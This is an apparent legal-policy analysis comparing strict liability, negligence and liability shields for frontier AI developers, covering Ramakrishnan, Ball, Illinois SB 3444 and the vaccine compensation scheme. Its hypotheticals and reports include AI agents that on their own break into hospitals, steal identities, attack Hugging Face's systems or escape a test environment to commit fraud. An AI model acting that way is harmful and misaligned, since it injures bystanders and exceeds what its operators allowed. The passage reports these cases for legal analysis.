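The argument has limits. In most of the medical examples the user is the one harmed, whereas advocates of strict liability worry mainly about strangers. A law that made developers strictly liable only to strangers would not affect most medical answers. The argument also assumes that a jury will see the benefits, but jurors would meet the family of one person who died and not the thousands of children who got the right dose. Ramakrishnan accepts that fear of mistaken verdicts would make developers too cautious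 under negligence as well. He proposes that judges dismiss weak claims early, but a developer that expects early dismissal has less reason to be careful.

The benefits of answering a question matter less when few people have a good reason to ask it. If a model refuses to explain how to make a virus more contagious, some researchers lose a useful tool, but the public loses far less than it would if models stopped answering questions about medicines. The objection is therefore very strong against strict liability for everything a model does and weaker against strict liability for a few extreme dangers.

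### Strict liability for dangerous abilities only

Some advocates have proposed limiting strict liability to certain kinds of harm. According to *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Legal Priorities Project recommended it for harm from attacks on critical infrastructure and from high-risk weapons, and for malicious use of stolen or openly released models. Under such a rule, developers could offer e-mail tools and coding lessons without strict liability, but would pay if a model's ability to design a pathogen led to an epidemic.

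Ramakrishnan doubts that courts can sort abilities in this way. The attacker in the hospital case, for example, needs to find flaws in the hospitals' software, but so do the hospitals' own security staff, who need to fix them. Both might give a model the same code and ask it the same question. If finding flaws counts as abnormally dangerous, the developer has a reason to refuse the staff as well. If only carrying out an attack counts, the developer escapes strict liability when the model finds a flaw and the attacker uses it himself.

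He also expects the case for strict liability to weaken as these abilities spread. Once many models can attack computer networks, releasing another one openly may help defenders more than it helps criminals, who could get a similar model elsewhere. A court applying negligence law could take that into account. He says that whether open models favor defenders is an unsettled empirical question.

Drawing a line is difficult, but less so for a legislature that describes what a model does instead of what it is able to do. California's law on frontier AI, for instance, defines catastrophic risk to include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A model that finds flaws for a hospital's security staff clearly falls outside that description. But so does a model that finds them for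 a criminal who then attacks the hospital himself, and advocates of strict liability would want to cover that case too.

The test in the Future of Life Institute's bill is the size of the harm, which a court can apply without classifying any ability. But if the programming tutor's pupil later shuts down forty hospitals, the harm meets the bill's threshold, and the developer's only defense is to argue that the model didn't legally cause the deaths.

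Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), object to choosing a single rule for AI. They argue that courts should apply negligence to some uses and harms and products liability or strict liability to others, with special legislation for the rest. They think earlier scholars made too much of nobody being able to see how a model reaches its decisions. A court can decide whether a company behaved reasonably, or whether a safer design was available, without knowing what went on inside the model. This answers one common argument against negligence, but it leaves a place for strict liability.

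Zachary Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, is more hostile to strict liability. He points out that an AI-enabled treadmill is nothing like an AI demolition robot, and that negligence and products liability have handled new technologies before. He also argues that no theory of tort law can justify a stricter system just for AI. Under such a system, a patient would have to prove carelessness if a doctor misread a scan, but not if software made the same mistake.

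Henderson argues against applying strict liability to all AI, but the main American proposals are narrower. For activities that could cause a catastrophe, he favors legislation written for the particular danger, and the institute could say that it has written such legislation.

### When a model behaves like a criminal

Victims still need evidence of carelessness that is inside the company, which is the problem that first attracted many scholars to strict liability. Ramakrishnan thinks most families could find that evidence eventually, but the search costs money, and a company can offer a smaller settlement to a family that might lose. His solution comes from the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a jury may conclude that someone in the warehouse was careless, even if nobody can say exactly what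 went wrong.

He would apply the same reasoning to models. Normally a judge can end a negligence case before the jury decides it if the plaintiff has no evidence of carelessness. Under the proposed malfunction rule, clearly wrong behavior by the model would be enough evidence, and the jury could find for the plaintiff without further evidence of what the developer did. A stronger version would require the jury to find for the plaintiff unless the developer proved that it had probably taken reasonable care.

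Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could define a malfunction as model behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety. Courts could also compare the model's behavior with what the developer specifically intended. He would accept leaving the term undefined for a while, as American courts once did with "defect". A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself would meet any sensible definition, as would one that agrees with a delusional man that his mother is plotting to murder him.

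The rule would also make victims less dependent on experts. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them and may still own shares. Independent testing groups rely on the same companies for access to models, so they have reason not to offend them. Families who can get their case to a jury by showing what a model did may not need to find an expert willing to testify against a developer.

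The rule would clearly help victims of the AI agent described earlier, which stole people's identities. It would also help victims of the attack on Hugging Face, because a person who broke into another company's systems would be committing a crime.

The hospital attack is a harder case because it depends on what the man told the model. If he revealed his plan and the model helped anyway, the families could argue that it behaved like an accomplice. But if he presented each step as a harmless programming task, the model would look more like the programming tutor, since a person who helps without knowing the purpose has normally committed no crime. The families would then need ordinary evidence of carelessness, such as a failure to notice a suspicious series of requests.

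The table compares the rules, assuming in each case that the victim can prove that the model caused the harm.

| What happened | Ordinary negligence | Negligence with the malfunction rule | Strict liability for all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent steals identities on its own initiative | Victims need evidence that the developer was careless | The jury can find for the victims because of the theft alone, but the developer can still win by showing that it took care | The developer pays |
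| A chatbot gives a reasonable but wrong diagnosis | The patient needs evidence that the developer was careless | No change | The developer pays |
| A model teaches programming to a future thief | A judge may well dismiss the claim | No change | The developer pays, unless the court treats the thief as the only legal cause |

In the first case, the malfunction rule comes close to strict liability. It resembles the Rhode Island bill SB 358, except that the bill could make the developer liable where Ramakrishnan's rule would only let the victims take their case to a jury. A developer that had tested the agent thoroughly might persuade the jury that it had done everything reasonable, and the victims would receive nothing. Ramakrishnan values that defense because it gives a developer a reason to be careful even when the damages would bankrupt it.

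He is open to strict products liability for malfunctions that are very strong evidence of carelessness, so he disagrees with the advocates only slightly about those cases. They still disagree sharply about reasonable mistakes and misuse, where he would require proof of fault and they might not.

Making carelessness easier to prove isn't enough for some victims, because negligence law often gives them no claim. If an AI sales agent defrauds a customer, for example, the customer could lose in court even after proving that the developer never tested the agent for dishonesty, because American courts generally don't make a careless defendant pay for a purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that commit fraud or similar wrongs. He finds some support in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which let the victims of a banker's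 fraud sue his employer, an investment bank, for failing to supervise him.

Negligence law also creates a problem with causation that strict liability avoids. Ramakrishnan reports Weil's argument that a victim who proves a developer skipped a safety test must still show that the test would have prevented the injury. That may be hard, since nobody can trace exactly why a model behaved as it did. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In 1998, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to infer causation when a careless act had raised the chance of a particular kind of accident and that kind of accident then happened.

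He suspects that strict liability could make causation harder to prove in doubtful cases. Strong evidence of carelessness makes judges more willing to find causation, and a plaintiff who doesn't have to prove carelessness may never present that evidence. He admits this is speculative. A plaintiff could still present the evidence, and one seeking punitive damages would have to.

### The incentive not to look

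Ramakrishnan doesn't think any liability rule is enough, because the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a company from finding out how dangerous its product is. A developer that tests its model thoroughly can later use the results to show that it was careful. But if the test reveals a danger, the results also help victims prove that the model caused their injuries and that the company knew about the danger when it released the model. Proof that it knew could expose the company to punitive damages.

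Raine v. OpenAI shows how a developer's internal records can help either side in a lawsuit. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI relied on its testing before release and said a published scorecard showed that GPT-4o had passed. The parents allege that the company released the model over the objections of some of its own safety researchers. A lawyer who read the complaint and the answer might advise other developers to keep testing but put less in writing.

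Ramakrishnan notes that lawsuits over toxic chemicals have created similar incentives. But regulators can order companies in such industries to test their products and report the results. American AI developers face much less of that pressure. The problem is especially serious for AI because the companies employ so many of the leading experts, and everyone else depends on them to find out whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon.

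*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that developers can improve safety and lower their costs by documenting how they manage risks. It also argues that voluntary safety standards already carry legal force, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not merely by what is common. A developer that follows a good standard and keeps records of doing so therefore has a better defense. This gives companies a good reason to document risks they have dealt with, but a weaker reason to document risks they have discovered and don't know how to fix, and frontier AI may have many of these.

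The evidence from AI itself is mixed. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one had reached that point. OpenAI was subject to negligence law throughout and still published both findings. But outsiders can't count the tests a company decided not to run, so they can learn little from two published warnings about how much companies leave uninvestigated.

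Strict liability should give developers less reason to fear evidence of their own carelessness, since they would have to pay whether or not they were careless. Expecting to pay for accidents also gives them a reason to look for dangers they can cheaply remove. But Ramakrishnan points out that evidence of recklessness would still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislatures could abolish both, but he thinks they shouldn't, because compensatory damages alone often deter too little.

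Strict liability could also give developers a stronger reason to hide what their models have done. Under negligence, a victim who proves causation must still prove carelessness, but under strict liability, proving causation is nearly enough to win. For example, a developer might be choosing between running a model on its own computers, where it can keep records of what users do, and publishing the model's parameters for anyone to download. Criminals can misuse the downloaded version more easily, and their victims have a harder time showing which model the criminals used.

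Suppose an attack would cause $1 billion in damage. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, the chance of an attack is 2%, and victims could trace 90% of attacks to the model. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, the chance rises to 4%, but victims could trace only 20% of attacks.

| | Expected harm ($ million) | Expected damages under strict liability ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
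| Model stays on the developer's computers | 20 | 18 |
| Developer publishes the parameters | 40 | 8 |

Strict liability makes the more dangerous choice $10 million cheaper. Under negligence, a developer that kept the model on its own computers and ran it carefully would expect to pay nothing, while one that carelessly published the parameters would expect to pay up to $8 million. A developer would therefore choose the safer option if juries could reliably tell the two apart. If juries excused both choices, liability would give the developer no reason to prefer either.

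Compared with negligence, strict liability makes it less risky for a company to know about a danger and more costly to leave evidence that its model caused harm. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for AI developers. Neither rule requires a company to tell the public what it has learned.

Lawsuits can also bring out information, though only after someone has been hurt. Plaintiffs who have to prove carelessness search for internal documents, and such searches have helped to bring about car recalls. Some scholars prefer negligence to strict liability for this reason. Ramakrishnan admits that the malfunction rule would weaken this effect, because it lets some plaintiffs win without searching. He accepts this because he thinks it is unfair to make a grieving family pay for an investigation that mainly benefits other people, and because the prospect of punitive damages should keep many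 plaintiffs searching anyway.

### Regulation before release

Legislatures could try to solve the problem within tort law. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that harms someone should pay extra damages if it failed to discover and disclose the incident or never hired independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, the directors of a company that hadn't hired such experts might have to pay personally. A company could also face penalties for not using a precaution that might have prevented the disaster and that a comparable developer already used.

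These penalties would give companies a reason to investigate, but each would apply only after someone had been harmed and had won in court. A company that thought a disaster unlikely, or hard to trace, might still accept the risk. Partly for this reason, he concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce the risks of their models, and must give government officials or independent firms the power to make sure they do. Such regulation could range from little more than disclosing safety test results to supervision as close as that of a nuclear power plant.

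Ramakrishnan has become more insistent about the need for regulation. In May 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung discussed in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* what tort law could do before and after regulation arrived. Weil, who wrote a reply, says they thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until there was meaningful regulation. They doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms, and they feared that it would change too slowly and that some developers would ignore the threat of liability. That September, Ramakrishnan wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities hadn't yet emerged. In 2026 he wrote that such abilities were now emerging.

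Weil objects that regulators know less about frontier models than the companies do and, unlike a jury, must act before they can study a failure. If a safety measure is obviously worth its cost, he argues, a company that expects to pay for accidents will adopt it without being told to. Regulators are also poorly placed to make companies look for new safety measures, since regulators can only require the ones they know about.

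This is a good objection to having regulators write detailed lists of precautions. It has less force against a law that requires companies to test for dangers and show the results to independent experts, because a regulator can require a test without knowing how it will turn out. Such a law would also give juries, and any insurers, better evidence about the risk. Someone would still have to decide what to do about a worrying result, and Weil's doubts about regulators apply to that decision.

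Weil would still use regulation to fill the gaps that liability leaves. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he accepts that companies will do too little safety research if rivals can freely copy the results, and he suggests prizes and public funding. He also warns that developers might move to countries with weaker liability rules, and that the threat of damages has little influence on government officials who use AI. In his reply to Ramakrishnan and his co-authors, he adds that some direct regulation of openly released models may be necessary.

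Ramakrishnan would keep tort law even under a strong regulator. Because the companies hold so much of the expertise, officials may lack the knowledge to challenge them, or may come to share the industry's views. If a regulator had approved the model that the hospital attacker used, Ramakrishnan would still want the families to be able to sue.

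## The case for limiting developers' liability

Other writers agree with Ramakrishnan that outsiders should check frontier developers before anyone gets hurt, but they would protect the developers from lawsuits in return. Under some of their proposals, the hospital families could prove the developer was careless and still receive no compensation from the developer. These writers argue that courts are poorly equipped to decide what a developer owes for its users' crimes, and that the threat of lawsuits can drive useful products off the market.

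### The comparison with telephones and electricity

The most developed proposal is Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball worked for several policy organizations when he wrote it. OpenAI hired him in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

Ball compares AI with the telephone network and the electricity supply. If someone defrauds thousands of people by telephone, the victims can't sue the telephone company. An electricity company may have to pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not when a customer uses its electricity to commit a crime. Ball expects AI to become a technology of this kind, with most other activities built on it. He writes that charging its makers for every misuse would come close to charging them for "the negative externalities of civilization itself".

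Ball also imagines a world in which people have the minds of apes until someone finds a spring whose water gives them human intelligence. The finder fences off the spring and sells the water. If he were liable for everything his customers later did with their intelligence, he would soon stop selling the water. Ball doubts that the usual rule limiting liability to foreseeable harm would help the seller, because intelligence plays a part in everything people do.

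The spring analogy is a good argument against making developers pay for all the harm their models contribute to, but a weaker one against a negligence rule. Under that rule, the seller would pay only if he had been careless, for example by selling a bottle to a man who said he wanted to outwit the guards at a bank. The telephone comparison is weak because the developer's own model writes the answers that a criminal uses, and the comparison with gun makers is weak for much the same reason. Ball himself points out that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country.

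Ball's practical objections apply to negligence as well as to strict liability. One is that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on a model from Anthropic, an American developer. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, the victim's easiest target would be Anthropic, however small its part in the harm.

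Ball also thinks negligence would amount to strict liability for developers that publish a model's parameters. These developers can't monitor how people use downloaded copies, so a plaintiff could always argue that keeping the model on the company's own computers would have been safer. But a jury could also weigh the benefits of open release, though a developer might not want to stake its business on the verdict.

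Lawsuits are also slow and expensive. Most end in dismissal or settlement, so they produce few precedents, and juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries. Only about half of the money paid in American tort cases reaches the victims, according to estimates Ball cites. He worries most about legal uncertainty while American companies compete with China. "One case, one court, one bad ruling", he warns, could set the American industry back by far more than a month.

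### Certification in exchange for protection

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license private organizations to set safety and security standards for AI developers. A developer could choose one of these organizations, submit to annual audits and receive a certificate if it met the standards. The certificate would protect it from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. A developer that opted out would remain under existing law.

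The federal version of the commission would include officials with relevant expertise, such as the director of the White House science office, and members appointed by Congress and the president. It could investigate the private organizations and revoke their licences, but it would not write detailed rules for AI. Ball wants several organizations to compete, partly because he thinks industries threatened by AI, from law to health care, could all lobby a single regulator to slow AI down. He also expects small private organizations to adopt new methods, including AI agents that monitor developers, faster than a government department would.

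A certified developer would lose its protection if it had acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence. The protection would never cover a developer's own use of its models. If a model escaped from a company's test environment and started defrauding people, the victims could sue the company. Hugging Face could also sue over an attack like the one by OpenAI's experimental models. The protection also would not block claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes.

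The hospital families would do worse under Ball's proposal. Suppose the developer had a certificate but reviewed its security alerts too slowly, and a reasonable company would have stopped the attacker. The families could recover damages under ordinary negligence law. Under the proposal, they would have to show gross negligence or something worse, and if they couldn't, their only claim would be against an attacker who has no money.

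"Misuse" could also cover more than crimes against strangers. A certified developer would have an incentive to argue, as OpenAI has in the Raine case, that a user who harmed himself had misused the model, and a court would have to decide whether Ball's protection applied.

Developers would also have an incentive to choose the most lenient certifier. Ball would counter this with a collective penalty. If a certifier ignored one company's failures, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a certifier with careless clients. This might work with many developers and many certifiers, but there are only a few frontier developers. If three of them used the same certifier, revoking its licence could expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, so the commission might hesitate to do it. Credit-rating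 agencies before the 2008 financial crisis are a discouraging precedent, since banks could choose whichever agency rated their securities highest.

Ball offers two ways to weaken the protection. The first would limit it to incidents below a set size, such as $500 million in property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above that ceiling, the developer would have either no protection or a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the court would assume it had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The second would replace the full protection with a rebuttable presumption against all tort claims. Ball accepts that some developers might then decline to take part.

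They would have reason to decline, because plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness. A presumption would add to that protection only if it required stronger evidence than usual or persuaded juries to give weight to the certificate. The ceiling seems better, because it would protect developers from a stream of smaller claims over users' crimes but still leave them a reason to worry about disasters.

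Ball doubts that this worry has much effect. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that liability alone gives companies a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. If he is right, removing liability for catastrophes would reduce safety only slightly. But protection from that liability would also give developers little reason to join his scheme, and they would join mainly to escape ordinary lawsuits.

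The essay also sketches a system in which AI agents negotiate a contract for each commercial use of a model, with the developer taking on more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. In exchange, developers would be shielded from tort claims. The contracts could compensate bystanders, but bystanders would have no part in negotiating them. Ball says the system probably wouldn't cover catastrophes unless it were combined with another scheme, such as technical standards or collective insurance.

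Some legislators have taken up the idea of private certification. According to Frazier's *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), the 2025 version of California's SB 813 offered developers a shield against liability claims if they complied with third-party standards. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that Connecticut's legislature passed a bill in 2026 for a voluntary pilot program in which independent organizations would assess AI systems.

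### Fifty states or one Congress

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, objects mainly to leaving AI liability to the states. He calls the lawsuit against Character.AI "unquestionably warranted", but he doubts that state courts and attorneys general have the expertise to apply AI laws consistently. When he wrote, American legislators were considering more than 1,000 bills on AI, most of them in the states. He expects such laws to make companies spend money on lawyers and paperwork instead of safety. AI companies sell the same model everywhere, so each new state law adds to the cost of a product sold nationwide. He also thinks it is too early to rely heavily on tort law, because people haven't yet settled what they expect from AI.

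Lyons (2025) makes a related argument in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. He argues that AI should be subject to the same general principles as everything else, because special penalties for using it would discourage adoption. His argument is against new liability rules for AI and leaves ordinary negligence liability in place.

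Weil replied to Frazier that the basic rules of negligence are much the same in every state. He argues that strict liability would cause even less trouble because it sets no specific requirements for companies to meet. Companies would have the same incentive in every state to make their models safe enough to be worth the damages they might owe. He accepts that there is a case for a federal liability rule, but not for blocking state rules while Congress does nothing.

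Weil is right that fifty liability rules would burden developers less than fifty sets of testing requirements, because a developer wouldn't need a separate version of its model for each state. But he goes too far when he says that strict liability avoids the problem entirely. States can still disagree about which models to cover, how large a disaster must be to trigger liability and whether to cap damages. The Future of Life Institute's bill even leaves each state to choose its own computing threshold. A developer might owe patients' families $10 million for each death in one state and nothing in a neighboring state.

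Congress could displace state rules altogether, which is called preemption. A few words in the statute can determine whether injured people keep their right to sue. In Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine (2002), a federal statute overrode any state "law or regulation" setting different safety standards for boats, but the Supreme Court held that a man whose wife had died after falling from a motorboat could still sue the engine's maker. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the statute overrode different state "requirements" for medical devices. The Court held that this also blocked lawsuits over a federally approved device, because a jury's verdict imposes a requirement too.

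In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws. The moratorium covered civil liability rules specific to AI but exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technologies. It would have blocked a statute such as Rhode Island's SB 358 but probably still allowed ordinary negligence suits. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill in July 2025.

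The debate resumed in 2026. In March, the White House and members of Congress introduced major proposals for a federal standard, but they disagreed about whether it should prioritize innovation or injured people, according to a policy brief in The Fulcrum. By June, Senator Marsha Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would combine protections for children and protections against deepfakes with some form of preemption of state AI laws, Transformer reported. "State AI laws" would most naturally mean statutes about AI, not the general law of negligence, but that would depend on the definition in the final text.

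Congress could add a clause that expressly preserves tort suits, though even that might not save all of them. In Geier v. American Honda (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a car without an airbag even though the federal statute had such a clause. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety devices, and a verdict against Honda would have taken that choice away. If a federal regulator gave AI developers a similar choice of safeguards, a developer could argue that suits against it should be blocked for the same reason.

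### The Illinois bill

Illinois considered going much further than Ball. In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", the disasters that most worry advocates of strict liability.

A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model had caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to happen because someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

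A model counted as a frontier model if training it took more than 10²⁶ computational operations or cost more than $100 million in computing. A smaller company whose model fell below both thresholds would have had no protection if that model caused the same disaster.

To qualify for protection, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a developer that should have known about the risk but didn't would keep its protection. The developer must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on its test results at release.

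These requirements were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a high-level summary of the company's tests, danger thresholds and precautions. It had to explain "whether and how" the company would use outside experts, so a company could comply by saying it wouldn't use any. Nobody had to approve the protocol, and the company could redact parts of it to protect security or trade secrets. A company could also skip the publications for a new model that didn't seem materially different from one it had already evaluated.

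To see what difference the bill would make, suppose a man tells an AI agent to shut down as many hospitals as it can. The agent breaks into forty hospitals by itself, and 130 patients die. The developer published its protocol and ran every test in it before release. Afterwards, it assigned too few people to monitor the agent, and they missed two weeks of warnings. The families can prove that this was careless and that proper monitoring would have prevented the deaths. A jury values each death at $10 million.

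The developer could owe $1.3 billion under ordinary negligence but would owe nothing under SB 3444, because it was careless but not reckless. It would keep the bill's protection despite failing to monitor the agent, since the bill required it to follow the protocol only before release. Small changes to the facts would change the result completely.

| What happened | Ordinary negligence | SB 3444 |
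|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone and 130 patients die | $1.3 billion | Nothing |
| The agent acts alone and 60 patients die, with no other serious injuries and less than $1 billion in damage | $600 million | $600 million, because the harm is too small for the bill to apply |
| The man directs each step of the attack and 130 patients die | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion, because a person was directing the model |
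| The agent acts alone, 130 patients die, and managers knew about the warnings and ignored them | $1.3 billion, and perhaps punitive damages | The same, because the developer was reckless |

A developer would therefore owe $600 million if 60 people died but nothing if 130 did. Ball's ceiling would instead protect developers from smaller claims and expose them to larger ones. In the Future of Life Institute's bill, strict liability begins at almost the same thresholds.

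The case in the third row would also produce a strange trial, because developers usually blame the user, whereas here the developer would want to prove that its model had acted alone. The families would try to show that the man's single instruction was a meaningful human intervention. The bill treats weapons differently. If a terrorist used a model to make a nerve agent that killed 130 people, the bill would protect a careless developer no matter how closely the terrorist had directed the model.

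OpenAI testified in support of the bill, and the sponsor described it as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer. Anthropic opposed the bill, and Cesar Fernandez, speaking for the company, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90 percent of the people it had polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Wired, cited in Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). The group commissioned the poll, which covered exemption in general, so the result is weak evidence of what voters would think about certification or a ceiling.

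In May OpenAI, the most prominent apparent supporter of the bill's central provision, disavowed it. Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did "not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", Transformer reported. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would bring state rules closer to emerging national standards, and that people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbor for support. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), and BillTrack50 (2026), which tracks legislation, listed no later action in mid-July.

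OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which the legislature passed. It requires the largest developers to follow a safety framework and let outside auditors check that they do. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to Capitol News Illinois. Private citizens can still sue developers for negligence, and a critical audit could help them prove it.

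### What happened to childhood vaccines

As evidence for the claim that liability destroys useful products, Ball lists COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media, which all grew with some protection from lawsuits. The list shows that new industries often receive such protection, but not that they needed it. Cars and most medicines became enormous industries while their makers faced lawsuits.

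The history of childhood vaccines in the United States is much better evidence. In the early 1980s, parents began suing the makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, many of them alleging that it had caused permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court's opinion in Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011) describes what followed. Plaintiffs filed nine product liability suits against the makers between 1978 and 1981, but by the middle of the decade they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American makers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine.

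Congress responded in 1986 with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which created a no-fault compensation scheme. Families apply to a federal court and don't have to show that the maker was careless or that the vaccine was defective. For injuries on an official list that appear within a set time, they don't have to prove causation either. The scheme pays medical costs and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. A levy on each dose funds it, now set at 75 cents for each disease prevented, or $2.25 for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. By 2025 the scheme had paid out more than $5 billion. Ball cites an estimate that 85% of its money reaches the victims, compared with about half in tort litigation.

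In return, the makers received strong protection. Anyone claiming more than $1,000 must apply to the scheme before suing. Families who reject its decision can still sue on some grounds, but the Supreme Court held in Bruesewitz that they can't argue that a properly made vaccine should have had a safer design.

The vaccine case supports the claim that liability can drive out a useful product, and it shows that mistaken lawsuits can have this effect. Later research mostly failed to confirm that the vaccine caused the brain damage alleged in many of the suits. Millions of infants received it at an age when some serious neurological disorders first appear, so some would have fallen ill soon after a dose anyway. AI developers could face the same problem. Among hundreds of millions of chatbot users, some would have killed themselves whatever the chatbot told them, and a grieving family may be unable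 to tell whether this was true of their relative. The risk of error is smaller when investigators can use a company's records to trace an attack step by step.

The comparison with vaccine makers is weaker when it comes to profit. The vaccine was cheap and earned its makers little compared with the claims against them, and much of its benefit went to people who never paid for it, as with the medical answers discussed earlier. Frontier developers also create benefits they can't charge for, but their commercial prospects are far better. In May 2026, when suits over chatbots were already under way, Transformer wrote that investors were reportedly preparing to value Anthropic at $900 billion. Liability is more likely to make such a company withdraw a particular service than leave the business. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under eighteen in November 2025, after several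 families had sued. Some teenagers lost a service they enjoyed, but the families who sued thought it was dangerous.

Vaccine makers also need approval from the Food and Drug Administration before they can sell a vaccine. This requirement matters because a flat levy doesn't reward care. A company that makes a safer measles vaccine pays the same 75 cents as its rivals. In her dissent in Bruesewitz, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that even with federal approval, the ruling left nobody to ensure that companies kept improving their designs. No American agency has to approve a frontier model before its release, so a similar levy on AI would leave a larger gap in oversight unless it came with an inspection system such as Ball's.

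The vaccine law took away some of injured families' claims but also created a fund to compensate them. Neither Ball's certification scheme nor SB 3444 includes such a fund. If the families of the 130 hospital patients received the vaccine scheme's payment for a death, they would get $32.5 million in total. That is far less than the $1.3 billion a jury might award, but SB 3444 would have left them with nothing from the developer.

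## When the harm is larger than the company can pay

If a jury awards the hospital patients' families $1.3 billion and the developer has only $300 million, the families can't collect $1 billion of what they are owed. Economists call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Such a company can't lose more than it has, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would exceed its assets.

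### Why the company ignores part of the harm

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, adapted his earlier model to such companies. Under strict liability, a company that can pay for all the harm it causes minimizes x + p(x)h, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and h is the harm. A company whose assets, A, are smaller than h can lose only A before it goes bankrupt, so it minimizes x + p(x)A and ignores any harm above A. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that costs $100,000 exactly like one that costs $30,000.

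In the earlier table of care levels, a company that could pay for the $100 million accident spent $2 million on care. Suppose the company has only $30 million. If it spends $2 million on care, it has a 3% chance of losing everything, and its total expected cost is $2.9 million. If it spends $1 million, the chance of an accident rises to 6%, but its total expected cost falls to $2.8 million, so it spends $1 million. With less than $25 million, it would spend nothing on care.

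The company will also take on projects it should drop. If a project earns $4 million before care and accidents, the company with $30 million gains $1.2 million. Society loses $3 million, because care and expected harm total $7 million. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

In Shavell's model, negligence law is better at getting companies to take care. Under strict liability, extra care only makes bankruptcy less likely, but under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the accident happens. If courts set reasonable care at $2 million, the company with $30 million would meet the standard, because falling short would cost it at least $2.8 million. Any company with more than $20 million would do the same, while poorer companies would spend nothing on care.

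### A $200 billion disaster and a $5 billion company

Ramakrishnan relies on this result when he argues that negligence law suits catastrophic risks better than strict liability does. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a disaster costing $200 billion. The disaster has a 2% chance of happening if the developer does nothing to prevent it, and the developer can choose among three safety regimes.

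| Safety regime | Cost ($ million) | Probability of disaster | Total cost to society ($ million) | Total cost to the company under strict liability ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but the company does best by choosing the basic one, which saves it $190 million on safety and adds $1.8 billion to the expected harm. Nearly all of that added harm would fall on other people. The company would switch to the advanced regime if it had more than $8 billion, and to the comprehensive regime if it had more than $37.5 billion.

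Ramakrishnan's figures support his claim that a negligence rule would give the company a significant incentive to adopt the advanced regime, but not his claim that it would do the same for the comprehensive regime. If courts require the advanced regime, the company would comply, because $50 million is less than the $60 million it would expect to pay if it kept the basic regime. If courts require the comprehensive regime, complying would cost $200 million, so the company would keep the basic regime and risk bankruptcy. Only a company with more than $30 billion would comply.

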